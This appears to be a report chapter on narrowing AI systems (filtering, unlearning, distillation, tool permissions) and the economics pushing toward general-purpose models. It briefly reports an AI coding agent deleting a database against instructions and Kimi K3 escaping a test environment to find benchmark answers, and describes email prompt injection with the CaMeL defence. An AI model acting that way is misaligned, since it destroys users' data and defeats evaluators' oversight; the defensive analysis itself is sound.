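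The filter will miss some dangerous documents and remove some harmless ones. Suppose 100 documents in a million are dangerous, and the filter catches 95% of them but also drops 1% of the harmless ones. It removes 95 dangerous documents and about 10,000 harmless ones, and misses five dangerous ones. Losing the harmless documents matters little if plenty of similar text remains, but it matters more if most of them were about one subject, such as vaccines.

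In 2025 O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the available text and others with the text on biological hazards removed. The filtered models did far worse on questions about those hazards, but about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. Removed abilities can sometimes be restored, but filtering was more than ten times as resistant to this as the methods they tried on models that were already trained.

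The drawback is that developers have to choose what to leave out before the most expensive stage of training. If they find a gap in the filter afterwards, they may have to start again.

### Hacking and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering had much less effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the company's earlier model, Kimi K3, with much more post-training, the stage after the initial training on large amounts of text. This post-training was mainly reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of fields.

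As the post-training grew, the model got steadily better at exploiting flaws in software. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a commentary on the release, reports that Moonshot traced this to two sources: security material in the general training data, and security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It also tested a version trained without these cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's test of exploiting real flaws:

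| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The extra training raised the score by 57 points without the cuts and by 48 points with them, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained even though Moonshot had tried to remove everything about hacking from that training. Some of the remaining improvement may come from material the filter missed. But exploiting a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as repairing one, such as reading unfamiliar code, working out what it does with unexpected input, and trying again after a failure. A company that removed those skills could not sell the model for coding. K3.1 Pro kept them and scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

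This may be why filtering worked better for biology. A model has to read an obscure fact about a virus somewhere, but it can build a skill from other skills. The timing also differed. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning, while K3.1 Pro started out as K3, so the cuts couldn't affect what K3 had already learned. A model that had never read anything about computer security might do much worse.

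The test is also small, probably 21 tasks or a small multiple of that, because all four scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21 to the nearest tenth of a percent. If it has 21, K3 solved 7, the released model 17 and the uncut version 19. The two-task difference between the released and uncut versions could easily be luck, but the rise from 7 to 17 is hard to explain that way. The results are therefore better evidence that hacking ability comes with general skill than that the cuts reduced it.

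The test also covers only part of hacking. The model gets three attempts at a program with a known flaw, along with the source code and a short hint. This doesn't show whether it could find a flaw nobody had reported or work its way through a company's network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested something closer to the network task, using simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on three new networks the model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Because Moonshot released only the version with the cuts, the result shows how capable that version is, but not how much the cuts affected its capability.

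Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to Baptista (2026) in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. On Moonshot's own test, the cuts moved the model from just above DeepSeek's model to just below it. That is consistent with the aim, which was to limit the model's rank among other models, not to make it narrow or harmless.

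### Unlearning

A developer who finds a dangerous ability in a finished model can try to train it away. This usually takes two collections of text, one on the subject to remove and one on everything worth keeping. The training then tries to make this total as small as possible:

total = what remains of the unwanted ability + α × damage to everything else

where α is a constant that sets how much the developer cares about the damage. With α near zero, the easiest solution would be to wreck the whole model.

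The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and its collaborators published one such method, called RMU, in 2024. RMU retrains a model so that text about the unwanted subject pushes its internal values towards a random pattern, which leaves little usable information for the later stages of the calculation. On ordinary text, the values stay close to what they were before. In a model with seven billion parameters, the score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 64% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%. The score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 58% to 57%.

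These are good results, but a low score on the hazardous questions could mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the model no longer outputs it. People with legitimate uses for the knowledge, including biologists who study how to stop a disease, can't get it from the model either.

### Why skills are hard to cut out

Finding and deleting the part of the network that holds an ability would be more convincing. Michaud and colleagues tried this on small networks that had learned to solve puzzles about strings of 0s and 1s. The task in each puzzle was to tell whether the number of 1s in certain positions was odd or even. A network learned two families of puzzles, each with three simple puzzles covering three positions apiece and a combined puzzle covering all nine.

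The researchers wanted to keep the combined puzzle from one family and lose the one from the other:

1. Remove a single neuron, one of the small units that make up the network, and measure how much the error on the wanted puzzle changes.
2. Put it back and do the same for every other neuron.
3. Delete neurons for good, starting with those that made the least difference, until the network can barely still do the wanted puzzle.

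The network often kept some of its skill at the unwanted puzzle to the end, which would not have happened if each family had its own neurons. How much it kept depended on the network's random starting values, and in some networks the families separated cleanly. Ordinary training rewards right answers regardless of which neurons produce them, so the same neuron can end up serving several skills.

A further round of training helped. For 10,000 steps, the researchers trained the networks on the wanted puzzle alone to minimise

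error + 0.001 × (sum of the sizes of all neurons)

where a neuron's size is the square root of the sum of its squared connection strengths. A neuron that contributes nothing to the wanted puzzle shrinks towards zero, because shrinking it lowers the second term at no cost to the first. After this, the unwanted puzzle was gone however many neurons they then deleted, and the network could do the wanted one with fewer neurons than before.

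Skills seemed harder to separate in language models. The researchers took a Llama model with about a billion parameters and tried to keep only its ability to predict Python code. Deleting the neurons that seemed least relevant to Python, then doing some retraining, worked about as well as deleting neurons at random and retraining. Their method didn't find a separate set of Python neurons, though they acknowledge that a more sophisticated way of choosing neurons might.

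### Training a small model in one field

Instead of taking abilities out of a large model, a developer can use it to teach a small one. In "distillation", the large model, or teacher, processes examples from a single field, and the small one, the student, learns to give the same outputs. Those outputs are probabilities, which contain more information than a right answer. After the Python words "for i in", for example, a teacher might give "range" a probability of 80% and "enumerate" 5%. The student trains to minimise

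sum over all possible next words of p × log(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a word and q is the student's. The total is zero when they agree on every word. The student learns other subjects only so far as they turn up in the examples.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. Their teacher network had 2,400 neurons between its input and output and recognised 98.7% of digits. Students that only had to recognise even digits needed at least 25 neurons, about 1% of the teacher's number, to reach 97% accuracy consistently. Cutting down the teacher and retraining it gave even smaller networks and needed fewer examples. A cut-down Llama model also predicted Python code better than a student of the same size, trained from scratch on the same amount of data with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model as its teacher, though the researchers call this result tentative.

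The researchers did not test what their narrow models could still do outside the chosen field. This hardly matters for digits, but it matters more for Python. Python files contain many English comments, and programs cover subjects from tax to chemistry, so a model trained only on Python would be less narrow than it sounds.

The teacher need not be an agent, so the Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose could in principle supply the examples.

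Distillation might also narrow a model by accident. In a test by the British and American governments' AI institutes, Kimi K3 did far worse at exploiting software flaws than the leading American models, which averaged 76.2%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this. K3 would be weaker at hacking if it had learned partly from another model's answers and those answers included little about it. This is conjecture, and any such narrowing did not last long, since K3.1 Pro closed much of the gap within months.

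### Skills that need broader ones first

Training a small model on its own field from the start, without a teacher, would be simpler. AlphaFold's developers did this with proteins, but Michaud and colleagues found a case where it fails.

They used the same kind of puzzle, this time with strings of 64 digits. Four simple puzzles covered four positions each, and a combined puzzle covered all 16. None of the 40 networks trained on the combined puzzle alone learned it within two billion examples. When they mixed in the simple puzzles, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined one, most of them within 200 million examples.

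A network that takes account of 15 of the 16 positions is still right only half the time, because the last digit can always change the answer. Finding some of the right positions therefore doesn't guide the network towards the rest. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that can already do the simple puzzles has a much easier job, because it only has to combine four answers. If an odd number of them are "odd", the total is odd.

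If useful skills are like this, a narrow training set won't always produce a good narrow model. In those cases, a lab would have to train a broad model first and then narrow it, and it would have the broad model in the meantime. A rule that allowed only narrow models would then need an exception for labs that make them this way.

No one knows how many useful skills are like this. The researchers call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad collection of text. Waymo's history mostly supports their point about cars, because its cars carried passengers for years before the company adapted a component from Gemini. Programming from a customer's request seems more likely to depend on broader skills, because the model has to understand the request before writing any code.

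### Limiting tools and permissions

The remaining method restricts the model's actions without changing its abilities. The model can act only through a separate program. When the model outputs a request to send an email or delete a file, the program checks the request against a list of rules and either carries it out or blocks it.

The rules that keep a model narrow have to be enforced outside it, because an instruction is only more text for the model to interpret. In July 2025 an AI coding agent wiped a software company's database even though its user had told it to change nothing. If the agent's account had lacked permission to alter the database, misreading the instruction would have done no damage.

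CaMeL, which researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in 2025, deals with a harder case. An assistant that handles email has to read messages from strangers, and a message may contain a hidden instruction, such as one to forward a private file. CaMeL divides the work:

1. One copy of the model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program.
2. Another copy reads the messages and extracts what the plan needs, such as a date or a name. It can't use any tools.
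3. An ordinary program carries out the plan. It records where each piece of information came from and blocks any step that breaks a rule, for example sending a file to an address that appears only in a stranger's message.

CaMeL completed 77% of a set of tasks in email, banking and travel, with a guarantee that its rules held. The same kind of assistant without protection completed 84%. The guarantee's value depends on how good the rules are, and somebody has to write a rule for each kind of harm.

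Barriers of this kind can have flaws that a capable model may find. Constantin recounts that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it got out of a closed test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. A robotic mower confined by a buried wire has no such skills. Narrowing a model's knowledge and narrowing its scope for action are separate precautions, and Bengio and colleagues list both. They also support each other, because a model that is bad at hacking is easier to keep inside a barrier. For simple jobs, such as summarising a document, a company can get some of the same benefit by choosing a weaker model.

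### Which kind of narrowness each method gives

The mower is narrow because of how it is built, AlphaFold because of its training, and an office agent because of its permissions. A small model trained in one field is most like AlphaFold, because broadening its abilities takes new data and more training.

Filtering also works through training, but it produces a general-purpose model with some abilities missing. The developer has to name each ability to leave out, so any dangerous ability that nobody thought of stays in. Naming hacking was not enough to keep it out. K3.1 Pro is still as general as its rivals, and it is not narrow at all compared with AlphaFold.

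Unlearning leaves a similar but less dependable gap. It may remove an ability, which makes the model narrower by training, or only stop the model from using that ability, which is closer to restricting its permissions. The developer may not know which has happened.

Limits on tools usually make a model narrow by permission. They can come closer to the mower's kind of narrowness if the connection a tool would need does not exist. An agent on a computer with no network hardware cannot send an email, whatever its instructions, until somebody installs the hardware.

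## Economic pressure toward generality, 2016 to 2026

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that AI systems that only advise people will lose out to systems that act. It responds to proposals like Karnofsky's, which would leave every action to a person.

Part of the argument is about speed. Suppose an AI system takes 50 minutes to draft a report and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. Dropping the check makes the work only 1.2 times as fast. If a better system drafts the report in one minute, dropping the check makes the work 11 times as fast. A company therefore gains more from removing the person as the system improves. Branwen gives the example of high-speed trading, where a firm would be too slow if staff approved each order. Because staff aren't involved in each order, it is hard for them to work out what is wrong and step in when a program fails,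 as at Knight Capital.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", players may consult a chess program during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, the programs were so good that human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided who lost.

Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and when to use other software. An agent can stop acting and only answer questions, so with enough training it should never do worse than a tool. This is reasonable as a claim about performance, but it leaves out safety. An agent that can delete files may delete the wrong ones, even if it answers questions as well as a tool does.

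The essay concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry that many copies could fail together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". AI companies have since put a lot of work into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites user demand as the commercial reason.

A narrow system can meet the demand for autonomy. A trading program that places its own orders is already an agent in Branwen's sense, and so is the system that cools Google's data centres. The pressure toward generality comes instead from the cost of building a separate system for every task.

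### A worked example

Suppose a company wants software to sort incoming documents. It can build a narrow system or adapt a general-purpose model. These figures are invented:

| | Narrow system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to build or adapt | $500,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost per use | 1 cent | 10 cents |

The two cost the same after n uses, where

500,000 + 0.01n = 20,000 + 0.10n

which gives n = 480,000 / 0.09, or about 5.3 million. A company with 100,000 documents a day would reach that number in under two months and should build the narrow system. A company with 1,000 a day would need more than 14 years, so it should use the general-purpose model.

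Suppose the price of using the general-purpose model falls 13-fold, to about 0.8 cents. It is then cheaper to set up and to use, so it costs less at any volume.

Errors can reverse this. Suppose each error costs the company $1,000, and that the general-purpose model makes one in every 10,000 uses while the narrow system makes one in every 10 million. Errors then add 10 cents to each use of the model and a hundredth of a cent to each use of the narrow system. The totals per use are about 10.77 cents and 1.01 cents, and the narrow system wins again above

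480,000 / (0.1077 − 0.0101) ≈ 4.9 million uses

Further price cuts would hardly matter, because nearly all of the model's cost now comes from errors. Even if the model were free to use, the narrow system would still be cheaper above about 5.3 million uses. Better accuracy would matter much more. If the model made a tenth as many errors, the narrow system would be cheaper only above about 63 million uses.

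The company could have someone check each result, but at $30 an hour, a ten-second check costs about 8 cents, nearly as much as the errors it might prevent.

### Why a bakery doesn't buy computer vision

The cost of building narrow systems has kept companies from automating many tasks that machines could do. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied this for computer vision, software that interprets images. The researchers identified 414 tasks in American businesses outside farming that such software might do, such as inspecting products for defects. They asked people who knew the work how accurate the software would have to be to take over each task, and compared the cost of a system that accurate with the wages it would save.

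In one study's example, a bakery has five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year and spending about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera system that could recognise spoiled food would save the bakery about $14,000 a year. In the study's main estimate, engineering costs $1,765,000 to build the system and $242,840 a year to maintain it, or roughly $3 million over five years. The system would therefore break even only at a company with about 200 bakers, before counting the cost of data and computing.

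Svanberg and colleagues found that the vision tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks. If data and computing were free and a small engineering team could do the work, the share would rise to 49%. Even a company with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. But if a single system could do each task for the whole economy, the tasks worth automating would account for 88% of the wages.

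These results are now out of date, because the costs are from about 2023 and the study assumed that companies would have to train a model further for each task. It gave two reasons to expect specialised models to survive. One was that progress in general-purpose models might slow as training costs rose, but progress has not slowed so far. The other was that companies hold private data. One manufacturer, for example, wanted to recognise its own parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, and no outside developer would have enough pictures of them. Private data is still a good reason to use a specialised model for a large catalogue of nearly identical parts. That reason is now weaker for a small catalogue, because the manufacturer can give a general-purpose model its catalogue pictures along with the customer's photograph.

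*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, modeled companies that could automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. It estimated that about 11% of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating when each firm built its own system. This figure is not directly comparable with the 23%, which counted only full replacement. Most of the saving came from partial automation, because the last few points of accuracy cost far more than the first ones.

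An invented example shows why, and also why sharing a system matters so much. Suppose a task costs each firm $1 million in wages, and each tenfold cut in the work left for people makes the system ten times as expensive to develop. The totals below include wages for the work that remains:

| Share the system handles | Development cost | Total for one firm | Total for 100 firms sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|
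| None | $0 | $1 million | $100 million |
| 90% | $50,000 | $150,000 | $10.05 million |
| 99% | $500,000 | $510,000 | $1.5 million |
| 99.9% | $5 million | $5.001 million | $5.1 million |

One firm alone should stop at 90%, but 100 firms together should pay for 99%. Sharing therefore leads to more systems and better ones, as Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues also found.

A shared system can still be narrow. A company could sell the same ingredient checker to every bakery in the country, but it would have to find and persuade the bakeries, and Svanberg and colleagues doubted that any supplier would win more than a fraction of such a market. The developer of a general-purpose model can spread its costs over different tasks as well as different firms. A bakery may already pay for the model to answer emails, in which case it can check ingredients by sending the model a photograph and asking, and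 nobody has to sell it a separate checker.

### Falling prices and rising spending

The 13-fold fall in the worked example is a real estimate for one year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

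The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year. Two years later, the decline has slowed to 4.7-fold a year. In the worked example, the model's price has to fall tenfold to match the narrow system's. That would take about 11 months at the average rate and 18 months at the 4.7-fold rate. A company that spends a year building a narrow system to save on running costs may therefore find the saving gone by the time it finishes.

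Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the yearly fall in price at five- to ten-fold, and cites earlier estimates ranging from about three-fold on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. Roodman and Bye call test scores an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. The price of an answer also excludes the cost of checking it, and a company that always moves to the newest model may pay more even as the price of last year's performance falls sharply.

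Spending on general-purpose models has grown rapidly. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Spending on specialised AI is harder to total because it is spread across hospitals, banks, factories and weather services that rarely report it separately. Anthropic's figures therefore can't show how much of the money going to general-purpose AI would otherwise have gone to narrow systems.

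### Skipping the measurement

Building a narrow system is expensive partly because its developers have to find out whether it works. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that general-purpose models let organisations skip this. They use the example of policing. A force that wants a narrow tool to estimate whether someone will reoffend has to go through several steps:

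1. Define exactly what the tool should predict.
2. Collect past cases in which the outcome is known.
3. Train the tool on some of these cases and count its errors on the rest.

The force can also use those counts to check whether the tool makes more errors about one ethnic group than another. It has the counts even if nobody was thinking about safety, because the tool can't be built without them.

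A general-purpose model requires none of these steps. An officer can ask it to summarise a witness statement without anyone having decided what a good summary must contain. Each new use takes only as long as writing a prompt. Suppose a force has a team that can assess ten uses of AI a year. The team can easily keep up if the force builds three narrow tools a year, but not if 2,000 officers write their own prompts.

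Requiring an officer to approve each result does not solve the problem. An officer can check a risk score against facts the tool didn't have. But the officer can't tell whether a summary of a 200-page file left something out without reading the file, which is the work the model was supposed to save. A supervisor may later rely on that summary to decide whether a child needs protection, even if the request for it seemed harmless at the time.

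Relins and Birks go too far in saying that accuracy can't be measured when a model's possible outputs are unlimited. A police force could take 500 old files, have experienced officers list the facts that matter in each, and count how many appear in the model's summaries. This test would miss subtler faults, such as slanted wording, and the force would have to repeat it when the model changed, but it would be far better than nothing. Their stronger point is that nothing about adopting a general-purpose model makes the force run such a test. They also acknowledge that narrow tools have a poor record in criminal justice, so measurement doesn't guarantee a good result.

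In the worked example, part of the $480,000 difference in set-up cost pays for measuring how often the system is wrong. A company that saves this money doesn't know its error rate, so it can't tell whether it made the cheaper choice.

### Where narrow systems keep their advantage

Certification favours narrow systems because a regulator can approve a fixed design for a stated job. Engineers could draw up a fault tree for automatic landing, but they can't for a large learned model. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that existing risk-management techniques may fall short even for narrower kinds of machine learning. General-purpose models are also harder to certify because they are replaced so often. An airliner may fly for 25 years, while AI companies release new models every few months, and test results for one model are weak evidence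 of how the next will behave.

Organisations that make important decisions about people have been slow to adopt even older kinds of AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour, such as crime, insurance claims and the mistreatment of children. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they report that most of these rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

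Such a method might add two points for each accident in the past five years and one point for a driver under 25, and set the premium from the total. A customer who objects, or a court, can see where the points came from. Narayanan and Kapoor regard safety as a major reason for the delay. Another reason may be that a more complicated model adds little when an insurer knows only ten facts about each driver.

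Speed and energy matter most in machinery. A PID controller computes each output with three multiplications and a few additions. A language model with ten billion parameters needs roughly 20 billion operations to produce one word. A refinery with thousands of control loops, each adjusting a valve every second, would gain nothing from the extra computation, and the delay could make the plant unstable. Simple control also saves energy in a battery-powered robotic mower.

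Small specialised models are also getting easier to make, because they can be trained on a general-purpose model's answers, a method called distillation. If this cut the cost of the narrow system in the worked example from $500,000 to $50,000, with the same error rates, the narrow system would be cheaper overall above about 310,000 uses instead of 4.9 million. The saving depends on somebody checking the general-purpose model's answers, because otherwise the small model will learn the mistakes in them.

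Competition among AI companies may push in the same direction. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that in March 2026 the best models of four companies were within 25 Elo points of each other in a ranking based on human votes. By the formula used for chess ratings, people would prefer the top model to the fourth only about 54% of the time. The report predicts that companies will compete more on cost, reliability and performance in particular fields. But they may well do that by giving a general-purpose model extra training in law or medicine, which would still leave it general.

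### Replaced, surrounded or never built

General-purpose models have replaced some narrow systems, mainly language systems. GPT-4 outperformed BloombergGPT in the same month Bloomberg announced it. Scripted chatbots and programs that copy figures from invoices are also vulnerable to replacement, especially because their errors are usually easy to correct afterwards.

There is little sign of this in refineries, on metro lines or in cockpits. The automated systems there have very high volumes, their errors can kill people, and their certificates or safety cases took years to obtain. General-purpose models are more likely to be used around these systems than to replace them. An engineer might use one to write a controller's code or search its maintenance records, while the controller works as before. Waymo's cars are an intermediate case because they use a component adapted from Gemini in a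 system that still only drives.

Adding general-purpose models around a narrow system can make it a weaker safeguard, even if the system itself doesn't change. Suppose a child-protection agency keeps its simple, well-tested risk score, but its staff start using a general-purpose model to summarise case files and fill in the form used to calculate the score. The score is as easy to inspect as before, but one of its inputs now comes from a model whose errors nobody has counted. Relins and Birks would therefore treat the whole chain as general-purpose AI, and their rule would also cover Waymo's newer design.

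General-purpose models probably have their largest effect on work that narrow systems never reached. Svanberg and colleagues found that tasks accounting for 77% of the wages paid for vision work were not worth automating with custom systems, and most of that work was in firms too small to pay for one. A bakery that starts using a general-purpose model to check its flour has no narrow system to replace, and neither does a supplier who sends one invoice a month. This conclusion is inferred from costs, because nobody seems to have counted how many companies adopting general-purpose models had used narrow systems before.

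Economic pressure may overcome voluntary narrowness mostly in new markets, while many existing narrow systems stay in place. Those systems are poor protection against the dangers of general-purpose AI, because keeping a refinery's control system narrow does nothing to limit a general-purpose agent working in an office.

### What a change in the law would do

The worked example assumes that the company pays for its own errors. Often it doesn't, because the loss falls on a customer who never finds out, or a contract makes someone else responsible. If the company pays only a share s of the harm, the narrow system wins above

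480,000 / (0.0999 × s − 0.0023) uses

provided that the bottom line is positive. With the invented figures, this gives:

| Share of the harm the company pays | Narrow system wins above |
|---|---|
| None | Never |
| 10% | 62 million uses |
| All of it | 4.9 million uses |
| Three times the harm | 1.6 million uses |

Full liability would therefore make a big difference to companies with millions of uses, but it would do almost nothing for narrow systems in small markets. A firm with 10,000 documents to sort would save at most a few thousand dollars by avoiding errors, too little to justify a $500,000 system. If the law made the general-purpose model too expensive, the firm would go back to employing a clerk.

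A law could instead require organisations to test each use of AI before relying on it, as Relins and Birks want for policing. If the test cost $200,000 for a general-purpose model, and developers of narrow systems already did equivalent work, the break-even point would fall from 4.9 million uses to about 2.9 million. But a bakery or a small law firm could not afford the test, so the requirement would mainly reduce automation. Regulators could soften this effect by testing common uses once for everyone, though that would restore some of the general-purpose model's cost advantage.

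What companies built would depend on the details of the rule. Under Aguirre's liability rules, for example, a company could avoid the strictest liability by keeping a general-purpose model under supervision, which might well be cheaper than building narrow systems. To favour narrow systems, a law would have to impose extra costs on generality itself and base them on the underlying model. Otherwise, companies could sell a general-purpose model in a package that appeared to do only one thing.

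Liability also depends on being able to trace the harm. Investigators can recover the recorders after a faulty autopilot crashes an aircraft, but if a model's summary leaves out a sentence and a social worker closes the case, there may be no record of the omission. The law would have to require organisations to keep the model's inputs and outputs so that somebody could compare them later.

Even under a strict rule, a company with $1 billion in assets can pay at most 1% of a $100 billion loss, so the rest of the risk costs it nothing. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer with more money would have a reason to price the danger in advance. But insurers need to spread their risks, and a fault in one general-purpose model could affect every company that uses it on the same day.
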